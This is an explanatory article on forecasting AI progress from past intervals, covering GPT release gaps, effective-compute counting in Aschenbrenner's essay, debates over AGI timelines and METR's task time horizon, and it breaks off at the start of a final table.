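# Forecasting AI progress from model generations and past milestones

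## What does it mean to forecast AI from past intervals?

Forecasting AI from past intervals means measuring how long an earlier advance took and assuming that a similar period will bring a similar advance. For example, OpenAI introduced its language model GPT-1 in June 2018 and GPT-5 in August 2025. Someone using this method would expect the seven years after GPT-5 to bring about as much progress as the seven years between the two models.

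The difference between GPT-1 and GPT-5 is easy to see because OpenAI gave the same fourteen prompts to its models from 2018, 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2025 and published the answers side by side. Asked what it would say to a future OpenAI model, GPT-1 produced a scrap of dialogue that could have come from a novel, in which a confused narrator wonders "if i 'm not crazy , who am i ?" GPT-5 listed sensible questions for its successor, including what people had got wrong about AI. Asked for a limerick about a dog, GPT-1 wrote three sentences of unrhymed prose about a woman who doesn't want to lie to someone. The LessWrong post *GPT-1 was a comedic genius* collects more of GPT-1's answers and often rates them the best of all the models', though for their comedy.

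### Language models and training

A large language model is a program that continues text. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model calculates these probabilities using adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-1 had 117 million parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

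Training sets the parameters, which start out random. A training program repeatedly runs the model over a huge body of text, compares its probabilities for the next word with the word that actually came next, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to make that word more likely. GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It could still do some rudimentary translation, summarizing and question answering without special training for those tasks.

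Developers now follow this stage, called pre-training, with post-training, in which they reinforce correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems, or answers that people rate as helpful. Afterwards, the parameters normally stay fixed while people use the model.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. OpenAI trained GPT-1 in thirty days on eight graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of this work), using about 10<sup>20</sup> operations. GPT-2 used 28 times as many, and GPT-3 used 130 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4. For GPT-6 Astra, it has disclosed only that the training run was its largest so far and used more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas, as reported in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI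 era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

What counts as a model's training compute is partly a matter of convention. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, counts only the final run that produces a model and leaves out earlier experiments, which can use a lot of compute. When a developer uses a large model to write training text for a smaller one, it is also unclear whether the large model's compute belongs in the smaller model's total. By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI multiplied training compute by around 100 with each whole-numbered GPT until GPT-5, which very likely took less than GPT-4.5, released five months earlier.

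Better algorithms get more out of the same computation. Forecasters often multiply the growth in computation by the gain from better algorithms and call the product effective compute. If a new model uses ten times as many operations as an old one, and better methods mean each operation does as much as three did before, effective compute has grown thirtyfold. Forecasters usually measure this growth in orders of magnitude, or powers of ten.

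### What forecasters mean by AGI

Most long-range forecasts of AI are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches a capable human across most or all cognitive work. This definition is loose, and forecasters use different thresholds. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*). Some forecasters require only human-level performance at most knowledge work, which excludes manual jobs.

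*AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (Bouchard, 2025) uses a much more demanding definition of AGI. An AGI must learn from as few examples as a person needs and be at least as reliable, so if people get a task right 99.999% of the time, it must too. It must also handle new problems as readily as people do and be as good at coming up with original ideas. Bouchard thought in October 2025 that no existing system was anything like this.

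Eleven months later, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, though according to Axios he left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. Brockman and Bouchard could agree about everything a model can and cannot do and still disagree about whether AGI exists. Likewise, two forecasters who give different years for AGI may be predicting different events.

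### Release dates and the months between them

A model generation is a major numbered release in a model family, such as GPT-3 or GPT-4. The table lists the dates of OpenAI's numbered releases and of three other events that forecasters often use as milestones.

| Event | Date | Months since the previous event in its group |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT generations** | | |
| GPT-1 | 11 June 2018 | – |
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 8.1 |
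| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | 15.4 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 33.5 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 28.8 |
| GPT-6 (Astra) | 3 September 2026 | 12.9 |
| **Milestones** | | |
| AlexNet | 30 September 2012 | – |
| Transformer paper | 12 June 2017 | 56.4 |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | 65.6 |

AlexNet was an image-recognition program built by three researchers at the University of Toronto. It won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a wide margin, which persuaded much of the field to take up deep learning, the training of artificial neural networks with many layers. *Attention Is All You Need*, written mostly by researchers at Google, introduced the transformer, the network design that the T in GPT stands for. OpenAI's ChatGPT let the public chat with a descendant of GPT-3.

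The five gaps between GPT generations average just under twenty months, but some of the dates involve a choice. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but, fearing misuse, did not release the full model until that November. Using the November date changes the gap before GPT-2 from about 8 months to about 17, and the gap after it from about 15 months to about 7. The GPT-3 date is when the paper came out, two weeks before outside developers got access. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organizations, with paying customers due to get access within days.

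Companies choose their models' version numbers. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at a model called GPT-5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes the GPT-5 that was released as a system with a fast model for most questions, a slower one for hard problems and a router that chooses between them. Counting only whole-number versions also skips the releases between GPT-5 and GPT-6, including GPT-5.2, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6.

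### The outside view and the inside view

Suppose a family wants to know when the extension to its house will be ready. The builder allows three weeks for the foundations, four for the walls, two for the roof and five for wiring and plaster, for a total of fourteen weeks. This is an inside view, a forecast based on the details of the particular case. If the family asked about the last twenty extensions of that size in town, it might learn that four were ready within fourteen weeks and half took longer than twenty-two. A forecast from those figures is an outside view, because it is based on how similar cases turned out and not on the builder's plan.

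The twenty extensions are the reference class, the past cases that the family judges similar enough to its own to be a guide. The base rate is how often, or how fast, the outcome occurred among them. Four of the twenty finished within fourteen weeks, so the base rate for finishing in that time is 20%. The family could have chosen a different class. This builder's own extensions would be a closer match, but there may be only three of them. All the building work in the county would supply hundreds of cases, but most would not be much like an extension.

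In discussions of AI, people have come to use "outside view" for several different things. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, quoted the paper that seems to have introduced the term, in which the outside view "focuses on the statistics of a class of cases chosen to be similar". After listing what people now called the outside view, including extending a trend line, deferring to surveys of experts, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction, Kokotajlo proposed that they drop the phrase and name the method they were using. On this stricter usage, reference class forecasting needs a decent number of closely similar cases, and a comparison with one or two looser ones is an analogy. One reader disagreed and kept using "outside view" and "inside view" for a broad contrast between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms.

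Trend extrapolation is on both of Kokotajlo's lists. It counts as an outside view when forecasters simply extend the line, and as an inside view when they also argue why this line is the one to extend. Forecasts from past intervals can also be either. "GPT-2 to GPT-4 took four years, so expect another step like it in four more" is an outside view with a very small reference class. It becomes an inside view once the forecaster adds that the step came from a vast increase in training compute and that companies can afford another such increase.

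### Three yardsticks

People who forecast AI from past intervals measure different things. Many use the generational gap, the distance between two model generations in time or capability, as a unit for predicting the next advance. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, for example, uses it to predict an amount of improvement. It estimates that the largest training run likely to be feasible by the end of the decade is 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, which would produce a model that exceeds GPT-4 in scale by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. If developers go ahead, Epoch AI suggests, the decade might end with an advance as drastic as the one from GPT-2's rudimentary text in 2019 to GPT-4's problem-solving in 2023.

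Forecasters can also look at maturation time, which is how long an idea takes to go from its first demonstration to wide and powerful use. It took about five and a half years to get from the transformer paper to ChatGPT, and seven to get from GPT-1 in 2018 to GPT-5. Maturation time matters most to people who think AGI will need a new paradigm, meaning a basic approach other than today's large language models, because it helps them estimate how quickly such an approach might mature once someone has it. The interval from GPT-1 to GPT-5 has already been used to answer Bouchard's doubts about 2032.

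Waiting time is the interval between one breakthrough and the next. The transformer came 56 months after AlexNet, and ChatGPT came 66 months after the transformer. A forecaster who treats these three as the same kind of event can use the waiting times to estimate a hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in the next year given that it has not happened yet. If breakthroughs are about five years apart on average and this chance is the same every year, the hazard rate is roughly one in five.

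The same interval can inform more than one kind of forecast. The 66 months from the transformer paper to ChatGPT can be treated as a maturation time, meaning the time one idea took to develop, which can help estimate how soon an idea that researchers already have will produce results. They can also be treated as a waiting time between two events, which can help estimate how soon the next event will come, even if nobody has yet had the idea behind it.

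### Dated and rolling forecasts

A dated forecast gives the probability that something happens by a fixed calendar date. For example, in October 2025 Bouchard put the chance of AGI within seven years at significantly less than 0.1%. A rolling forecast always places the event the same distance ahead, such as "about twenty years away" in 2006 and again in 2026. The wording doesn't always show which kind a forecast is. "Within seven years", said once, points to a particular year, but someone who repeats it every year moves the date each time.

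Both kinds can come from the same belief. Suppose someone thinks an event has a constant hazard rate of 5% a year. The expected wait is then twenty years, and if nothing has happened five years later, it is still twenty years. But the chance of the event by a fixed deadline falls as the deadline approaches if the event still hasn't happened. With seven years to go, it is 1 − 0.95<sup>7</sup>, or about 30%, and with two years to go, it is 1 − 0.95<sup>2</sup>, or about 10%.

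A forecast that AGI will exist by a certain date implies that everything in the forecaster's definition of AGI will exist by then. For example, the definition might include continual learning, which is the ability to keep acquiring lasting knowledge and skills from experience after initial training. A forecaster who uses that definition and expects AGI by 2032 must also expect continual learning by 2032.

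## How does the gap between two models become a forecast?

To predict progress from the gap between two models, a forecaster has to decide what caused the improvement, measure how fast that cause is growing and estimate when it will have grown by the same amount again. A famous example is *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. He measured the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, expected another step of that size by the end of 2027 and concluded that it could well lead to AGI. By AGI he meant an AI that could do all the work of an AI researcher or engineer, though he allowed that robotics might take longer.

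### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2, released in 2019, to a preschooler. It could write a few plausible sentences but could barely count to five, and its summaries of articles were hardly better than three random sentences from the text. He compared GPT-3 to an elementary school student because it could do very basic arithmetic and write simple marketing copy. He compared GPT-4, released in 2023, to a smart high-schooler. It could write and debug fairly complicated code and outscored most students on college entrance exams. A child takes about thirteen years to get from preschool to the end of high school, and the models took four, so Aschenbrenner estimated that AI was advancing roughly three times as fast as a child. He admitted that the comparison was highly imperfect.

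He then looked for the cause, starting with effective compute. Using Epoch AI's figures, he estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with 3,000 to 10,000 times as many operations as GPT-2, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude. He estimated that better algorithms had contributed another 1 to 2. Orders of magnitude are exponents, so he multiplied the two gains by adding these numbers, for a total of 4.5 to 6.

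For the next step, he extended two trends. The training compute of leading models had roughly tripled every year for a decade and a half, which is about half an order of magnitude a year. Better algorithms had been cutting the compute needed to reach a given level of performance at about the same rate. Together, the two trends increase effective compute tenfold a year, or by one order of magnitude.

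He thought training compute would very likely grow by two more orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, which would take a cluster of chips costing tens of billions of dollars. He thought growth of three orders of magnitude was plausible, which would take a cluster costing over $100 billion.

| Orders of magnitude | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
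| Better algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 (best guess 2) |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6 (best guess 5) |
| As a multiple | 30,000 to 1 million | 1,000 to 1 million (best guess 100,000) |

To illustrate the best guess, Aschenbrenner supposed that GPT-4 took three months to train, or about 130,000 minutes. Under that guess, by 2027 a leading company could train a model as good as GPT-4 in about a minute.

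The ranges are wide enough to produce quite different forecasts. Growth of 3 orders of magnitude would be only half to two-thirds of the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, while growth of 6 would be between one and one and a third times that step. The trends alone give 4.8 orders of magnitude between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the end of 2027. At that pace, effective compute would repeat its growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4 between September 2027 and March 2029. The first step took only four years because OpenAI increased its compute unusually quickly between GPT-2 and GPT-3, going from a small experiment to a whole data center.

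### From chatbot to coworker

Aschenbrenner left progress from "unhobbling" out of these totals because he found it hard to measure. Unhobbling is his term for changes that let a model make better use of abilities it already has. Most people do much better at a hard math problem with a scratchpad than when they have to give the first answer that comes to mind. Similarly, letting a model write out its reasoning step by step could be worth more than a tenfold increase in effective compute on such problems. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that the base model behind GPT-4 alone completed 5% of a set of computer tasks, and that better post-training, tools and supporting software raised this to nearly 40%.

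The step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 included a shift from text predictor to chatbot. Aschenbrenner expected the next step to include a shift from chatbot to agent, an AI that carries out a long series of actions by itself. He expected that by 2027 such an agent would be like a remote coworker who joins a company, reads its documents, messages colleagues and works independently for weeks to finish a project.

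Much of this depended on getting models to think for longer. GPT-4 could make good use of a few hundred tokens of reasoning. Situational Awareness equates that to a few minutes of a person's thought, and millions of tokens to several months. Aschenbrenner cited a 2021 result by Jones that, in the board game Hex, 1.2 orders of magnitude more computation during play could replace about one order of magnitude in training. If language models worked the same way, 4 more orders of magnitude of computation for thinking would be worth about 3 in training.

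### What the forecast assumes

Two months after Aschenbrenner's essay came out, Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the essay's case for imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner discussed some of them openly and passed over others.

Counting orders of magnitude only works if each one brings a similar improvement. Aschenbrenner pointed out that models had improved consistently at predicting text over about fifteen orders of magnitude, and that OpenAI had found a steady trend in GPT-4's programming scores over six. But you can't tell from a steady trend in one score when a model will be able to do something else. His own example of MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions, shows this. In 2021 the best models solved about 5% of the problems, and its creators concluded from scaling trends that just making models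 bigger would be an impractical way to do well. A year later the best score was 50%. Aschenbrenner took this as a lesson never to bet against deep learning, but it is also a case of people extrapolating a trend and getting the date badly wrong.

The inputs also have to keep growing, and Aschenbrenner's main worry about this was that developers were running out of text. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, and a large public copy of the web came to only about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. Training on the same text again helps for a while, but the benefit almost disappears after about sixteen passes. He thought there was "a very real chance" that this shortage would stall progress, though he expected the companies to find a way around it.

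The forecast also assumes that the school ladder has equal steps and continues past graduate school. School years measure how long a child has been growing up, not amounts of ability, so the compute it took to get from preschool to high school may not be enough to get from high school to a research job. There are no grades above graduate school, so when Aschenbrenner extended his chart upward to an "automated AI researcher/engineer", he had to choose where to put it.

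Finally, the forecast holds only if more compute, better algorithms or the known kinds of unhobbling will provide everything essential to AGI. Aschenbrenner listed long-term memory among the things that models lacked in 2024. He compared GPT-4 to a smart new employee who had arrived five minutes ago and never got to the end of the first month. He noted that people turn what they read in a textbook into lasting skills through practice, while models had no equivalent way to move what they learned during a conversation into their parameters. He thought that longer inputs or new training methods would probably solve this. If the solution requires an idea that nobody has had yet, counting orders of magnitude won't predict when someone will have it.

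### The school ladder without the arithmetic

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen debated a simpler version of the argument that leaves out compute. Demski, who began with roughly even odds of a self-improving general AI by 2029, assigned the models school levels that differ from Aschenbrenner's. Demski argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level.

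| Model | Released | Aschenbrenner's level | Demski's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | – | elementary school |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | preschool | middle school |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | elementary school | high school |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | smart high-schooler | undergraduate |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | – | graduate school |

Demski rated the early models on their writing, and even by that measure, elementary school is a generous rating for GPT-1, whose limerick about a dog didn't rhyme. The two ladders' ratings of GPT-2 differ by about eight years in a child's age. Demski's rungs are also between 8 and 34 months apart, so the ladder doesn't imply any particular date for the next one.

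Benson-Tilsen answered that it would be no coincidence if models stopped near human level, because they learn from text that people wrote. Demski agreed that this defeated the simple form of the argument and offered a better one, which was that companies had already changed their post-training methods twice to get past such a ceiling. OpenAI started using human ratings before ChatGPT came out, which helped because people can often recognize a better answer than they could write. In 2024 it added problems whose answers a program can check, which in principle let models go beyond what any rater could judge.

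Benson-Tilsen's deeper objection was that the ladder measures the wrong thing. Benchmarks tend to consist of short, similar tasks with clear right answers, which makes them poor tests of general intelligence. On this view, Aschenbrenner's chart is accurate for some abilities but wrong for others that matter more. The most important of these is coming up with one's own ideas, as Benson-Tilsen thinks children do when they form the concept of a chair before they learn the word.

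Demski largely agreed about the models of the time. They explained category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, as well as a textbook does, then made basic mistakes when Demski asked them to apply it in a slightly new way. But Demski thought the models were already a little creative, and worried that people would keep redefining creativity as whatever AI couldn't yet do.

Benson-Tilsen explained why a rising line might not continue by imagining someone who saw carriages go from one horse to two, four and eight, and predicted that a team of horses would soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but only because people invented other ways of moving them. Demski broadly agreed but said this didn't settle much about AI, where researchers were inventing new methods all the time. But big changes in training seemed to come only about once every two years, which left time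 for one or two before AI would have to start speeding up the research itself. By the end, Demski had come down to about 30% for an intelligence explosion, a runaway process of AI improving AI, before 2030. Benson-Tilsen put the chance that the leading companies' current work would lead to AGI by then at under 4%. They had read the same chart, and they disagreed mostly because they differed on how many new ideas AGI still needed.

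### Why progress might slow around 2030

In March 2025 Benjamin Todd asked what explained the leap from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and whether there would be another. He estimated that training compute was growing fourfold a year and that better algorithms made it go three times as far each year, so effective compute was growing twelvefold a year. The leap from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had involved a 300,000-fold increase in effective compute. At Todd's estimated rate, another increase of that size would take just over five years, or until spring 2028 if the count starts at GPT-4's release.

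Todd also gave a lot of weight to three newer sources of progress: training models to reason on problems with checkable answers, letting them think for longer, and building software that turns them into agents. A small improvement in reliability can make a big difference to an agent. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, its chance of completing a twenty-step task is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 12%. At 99% per step, the chance is 82%. So a model that improves smoothly may still become useful quite suddenly.

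Todd expected growth in compute to run into trouble soon after 2028:

- **Money:** A training run for a model as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2 would cost about $10 billion, which the largest technology companies could afford. Another tenfold increase would take hundreds of billions in investment, more than their annual profits.
- **Electricity:** AI chips were on course to use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028. Ten times as many would need 40%.
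- **Chips:** Todd thought TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, could comfortably make five times as many, but that fifty times as many would be a huge challenge.
- **Researchers:** OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000. As easy discoveries run out, it takes more and more people to keep up the same rate of progress, and eventually there aren't enough.

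Todd calculated that if growth fell from threefold to 50% a year, a step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over fourteen years instead of two and a half. That is about right if 50% is the combined growth of compute and algorithms, but if each grows by 50%, the step would take closer to seven years.

Todd therefore expected that either AI would become good enough by around 2030 to pay for its own growth and help with AI research, or progress would slow markedly. Todd thought these outcomes about equally likely, though Todd's estimate for the first ranged from 30% to 80% on different days. A war over Taiwan or a more gradual slowdown could make the two outcomes less distinct.

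Aschenbrenner had reasoned similarly. He used to think it arbitrary to expect AGI in this decade more than any other, but decided that he should be uncertain about how many orders of magnitude of effective compute AGI would take, rather than how many years. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI needs up to ten more orders of magnitude and considers each equally likely to be the one that brings it. While effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, each year has a 10% chance of bringing AGI. If growth slows to one order of magnitude every four years, the chance falls to 2.5% a year.

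Demski made a similar case, which Benson-Tilsen found hard to accept. He asked why the forecast should suddenly jump by decades if AGI might still need only a small or moderate adjustment to the algorithms when the money runs out. Demski replied that funding and talent would dry up, and that the failure would itself be some evidence that deep learning was the wrong approach. Both reasons support forecasting a slowdown, but neither makes the chance of AGI fall to zero in 2030. How severe the slowdown is depends on how much of the work still needs money and people.

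Todd also set out the case against rapid progress. Much of a professional's work is ill-defined, depends on knowing a lot about the situation and takes months to show results. Models are hard to train on such work because no program can quickly check it. AI might then do very well on benchmarks but remain a tool for the people who do this work. Benson-Tilsen expected something similar.

### The 2027 forecast in late 2026

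Aschenbrenner's predictions about inputs have done well. In March 2026, for the forum post *How did Leopold do?* (2026), Anthropic's Claude compared his essay's main claims with evidence from the web. It rated infrastructure investment and gains in algorithmic efficiency as ahead of his forecasts and revenue as behind, with a best figure of $60 billion a year against the $100 billion he had predicted for mid-2026. This was a quick check by a language model, with two rounds of criticism from Google's Gemini, and it predates GPT-6 by half a year. Stephen Witt likewise wrote in the New Yorker, as quoted in Varun's *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2026), that AI spending on the scale of the US defense budget was among the predictions for 2027 that had already come true.

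These results support the assumption that inputs would keep growing, but they don't confirm that 5 orders of magnitude of effective compute produce one step, especially since GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Todd credited much of the progress after mid-2024 to training models to reason and letting them think for longer. Aschenbrenner had predicted that too, but he classed it as unhobbling, which he left out of his count. He may have predicted the size of the improvement correctly without correctly explaining its source.

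His prediction about exams came true quickly. When he was writing, the best score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was about 60%, compared with about 80% for people with PhDs in the relevant subject. He expected models to master the test within a generation or two. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, by Dubach, reports that by May 2026 GPT-5 had scored 88.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 94.3%. Witt went further and wrote that AI now outperformed even PhDs at intellectual tasks. Models evidently did improve past the graduate-school level, at least on questions with definite answers, and learning from human text did not keep them below the experts. This supports Demski's reply about training on checkable problems, but it is weaker evidence about work that is harder to mark.

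The coworker was slower to appear. In March 2026, *How did Leopold do?* rated the use of tools as on track but found that companies still couldn't simply drop AI into a job. By the autumn, companies were giving agents much more to do. The Tencent News article *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026) reported that OpenAI's research organization was getting about eight days of agent work for every day of human work, up from 0.7 in May 2025. The figures come from a letter that Aschenbrenner, who now runs an investment fund, sent to his investors in November. They measure how much work agents do, not how much of that work is useful, but they fit his forecast of a shift from chatbots to agents.

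They also show that people were still doing some of the research. By Aschenbrenner's definition, AGI had not arrived by early December 2026, although OpenAI's Greg Brockman believed the company had reached it. Aschenbrenner's forecast still had until the end of 2027 to come true. Informed people disagreed about whether a harder milestone would be reached before 2029: an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by Patel (2026), Ege Erdil put the chance at around 20% and Daniel Kokotajlo at over 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Someone could accept nearly all of Aschenbrenner's successful predictions and still agree with Erdil, because AI could score well on exams and agents could do a lot of work while still lacking something essential.

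Aschenbrenner has become bolder. His investor letter predicts "full-on superintelligence in 2028" (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*). He has a financial stake in this prediction, since his fund's largest private investment is in Anthropic, and it lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026. He also no longer assumes a steady pace. According to 晓静, he expects AI research by AI to produce two to six years of progress at the 2024 rate in 2027, with a median of about three. At three times the old rate, a step that used to take four years would take sixteen months.

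## Are model generations equal steps?

A forecast like Aschenbrenner's, which expects another step the size of the last one, only works if the steps are comparable. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Epoch AI compared its improvement on GPT-4 with GPT-4's improvement on GPT-3. Both models did far better than their predecessors on the benchmarks people cared about at the time. But the benchmarks were different, so we can't tell from the scores which step was bigger.

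### Choosing benchmarks for three models

By 2025, the tests that GPT-3 could partly pass had become too easy to tell the best models apart. OpenAI's o3 scored 93% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and its o4-mini scored 99% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when models score so close to 100% that even a much better model couldn't score much higher. Tests hard enough for GPT-5 are too hard for a model like GPT-3, which would get almost nothing right.

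Epoch AI therefore chose separate tests for each step. To capture how much progress people had perceived, it looked for tests that people in AI often cited at the time and that the earlier model struggled with. This method favors large gains, since a model has the most room to improve on tests its predecessor did poorly on.

On three of the tests, Epoch AI couldn't find results for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, so it used later versions, one of them from April 2024. These were probably better than the original, so the comparison probably understates GPT-5's gain. Epoch AI acknowledged that its selection was subjective and that it measured improvement in percentage points. By that measure, going from 50% to 55% counts as much as going from 90% to 95%, which is arguably harder.

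Epoch AI did find one measure that covers all three models, METR's task time horizon.

### The task time horizon

The task time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means how long a task takes a skilled person. The method, as given in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has four steps:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do self-contained tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, or an expert's estimate if it has no reliable times.
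2. The model attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

The curve, which METR (2026) gives in a slightly different form, is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. For example, if β is 1, a model with a one-hour horizon has a 67% chance on a half-hour task and a 33% chance on a two-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is fifteen minutes.

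The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the model works. When AI agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to each project, so its two-hour tasks are closer to two hours of work for a new hire than for someone who knows the job.

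According to the original measurements, which Epoch AI lists, GPT-3 had a horizon of 0.15 minutes, or nine seconds. GPT-4's was 5.4 minutes and GPT-5's was 137. The horizon therefore rose about 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The later step was smaller, but it also took less time. To compare their speeds, divide the length of each gap by the number of doublings, which is the base-2 logarithm of the increase:

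- **GPT-3 to GPT-4:** log<sub>2</sub> 36 = 5.2 doublings in 33.5 months, or one every 6.5 months.
- **GPT-4 to GPT-5:** log<sub>2</sub> 25 = 4.6 doublings in 28.8 months, or one every 6.2 months.

By this measure, GPT-5's gain was smaller than GPT-4's 36-fold gain, but the horizon grew at almost the same rate in both generations. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reports that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and both generations are close to that trend. A forecast that GPT-5 would repeat GPT-4's gain would have been too optimistic, while one that extended the trend by date would have been close.

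But the result depends on the tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-4's horizon falls to 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's rises to 214 minutes, so the step between them is 61-fold, with a doubling every 4.9 months. METR didn't retest GPT-3, but if its old figure of nine seconds still holds, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 shrinks to 23-fold, with a doubling every 7.4 months. These figures suggest that progress sped up from one step to the next, whereas the earlier figures for the same models suggested a steady pace.

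The uncertainty around each figure is also large. METR gives a range of 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4 and 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5. Combining the extremes gives an increase of anywhere from 17-fold to 300-fold, but this overstates the uncertainty because both models took the same tests and some of the errors cancel out. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that changes all the horizons by the same factor doesn't affect the ratios between them.

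### How the scale decides the answer

Suppose one generation raises the score on a hard test from 2% to 4%, and a later generation raises it from 10% to 20%. In percentage points, the later gain is five times as large. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, the gains are the same size because the score doubled both times. The gains differ again when measured by mistakes, which fell by 2% the first time, from 98 in a hundred to 96, and by 11% the second time, from 90 to 80.

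The time horizon formula shows how much this can matter for real models. The table shows the scores GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would get on a test of one-minute tasks and on a test of one-hour tasks. It uses their original horizons and assumes, as a simplification, that β is 1 for all three.

| Test | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 | Gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
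| One-minute tasks | 13% | 84% | 99% | 71 points | 15 points |
| One-hour tasks | 0.2% | 8% | 70% | 8 points | 61 points |

On the easy test, GPT-4 was the breakthrough and GPT-5 was a modest update, but the hard test showed the reverse. The horizon grew by 5 minutes with GPT-4 and by 132 minutes with GPT-5, so the later step was 25 times as large in minutes but slightly smaller in doublings.

Soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023, a commenter in an online discussion argued that progress had slowed. GPT-3 had followed GPT-2 by about a year, and GPT-4 had taken almost three more, so at a steady pace the step to GPT-4 should have been about three times as large. The two steps seemed about the same size to the commenter, which would mean that progress was only a third as fast as before.

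The arithmetic is correct, but whether two steps are the same size depends on the scale. The same commenter later conceded that two measures can rank every model in the same order but give different rates of progress. If you replace a score *y* with some function of it, *f*(*y*), the rate of change goes from d*y*/d*t* to *f*′(*y*) × d*y*/d*t*, so progress looks faster wherever the function is steep. For example, GPT-3.5 beat about 10% of test-takers on the bar exam and GPT-4 beat about 90%, so someone who cared mainly about that exam could reasonably think that progress had sped up. The person who originally said that progress was continuing "without slowing" offered a weaker claim, that it was continuing without hitting a wall. This claim hardly depends on the scale, but it is much less useful for forecasting.

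Doublings of the time horizon are easy to extrapolate because the trend has been fairly straight, but they are still only one choice of unit. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. He found that difficulty barely increases between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

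GPT-4 was already in the 2-to-30-minute range, where doublings are easier. About half of the doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5 fell in that range, compared with about a quarter of those between GPT-3 and GPT-4. On a scale that adjusted for this difference, the step to GPT-5 would look smaller than its 25-fold or 61-fold increase suggests.

### What a version number marks

Up to GPT-4, a new whole number in a GPT model's name meant far more training compute. The table combines training compute estimates from Epoch AI's data with the original time horizons.

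| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the previous model | 50% time horizon | Multiple of the previous model |
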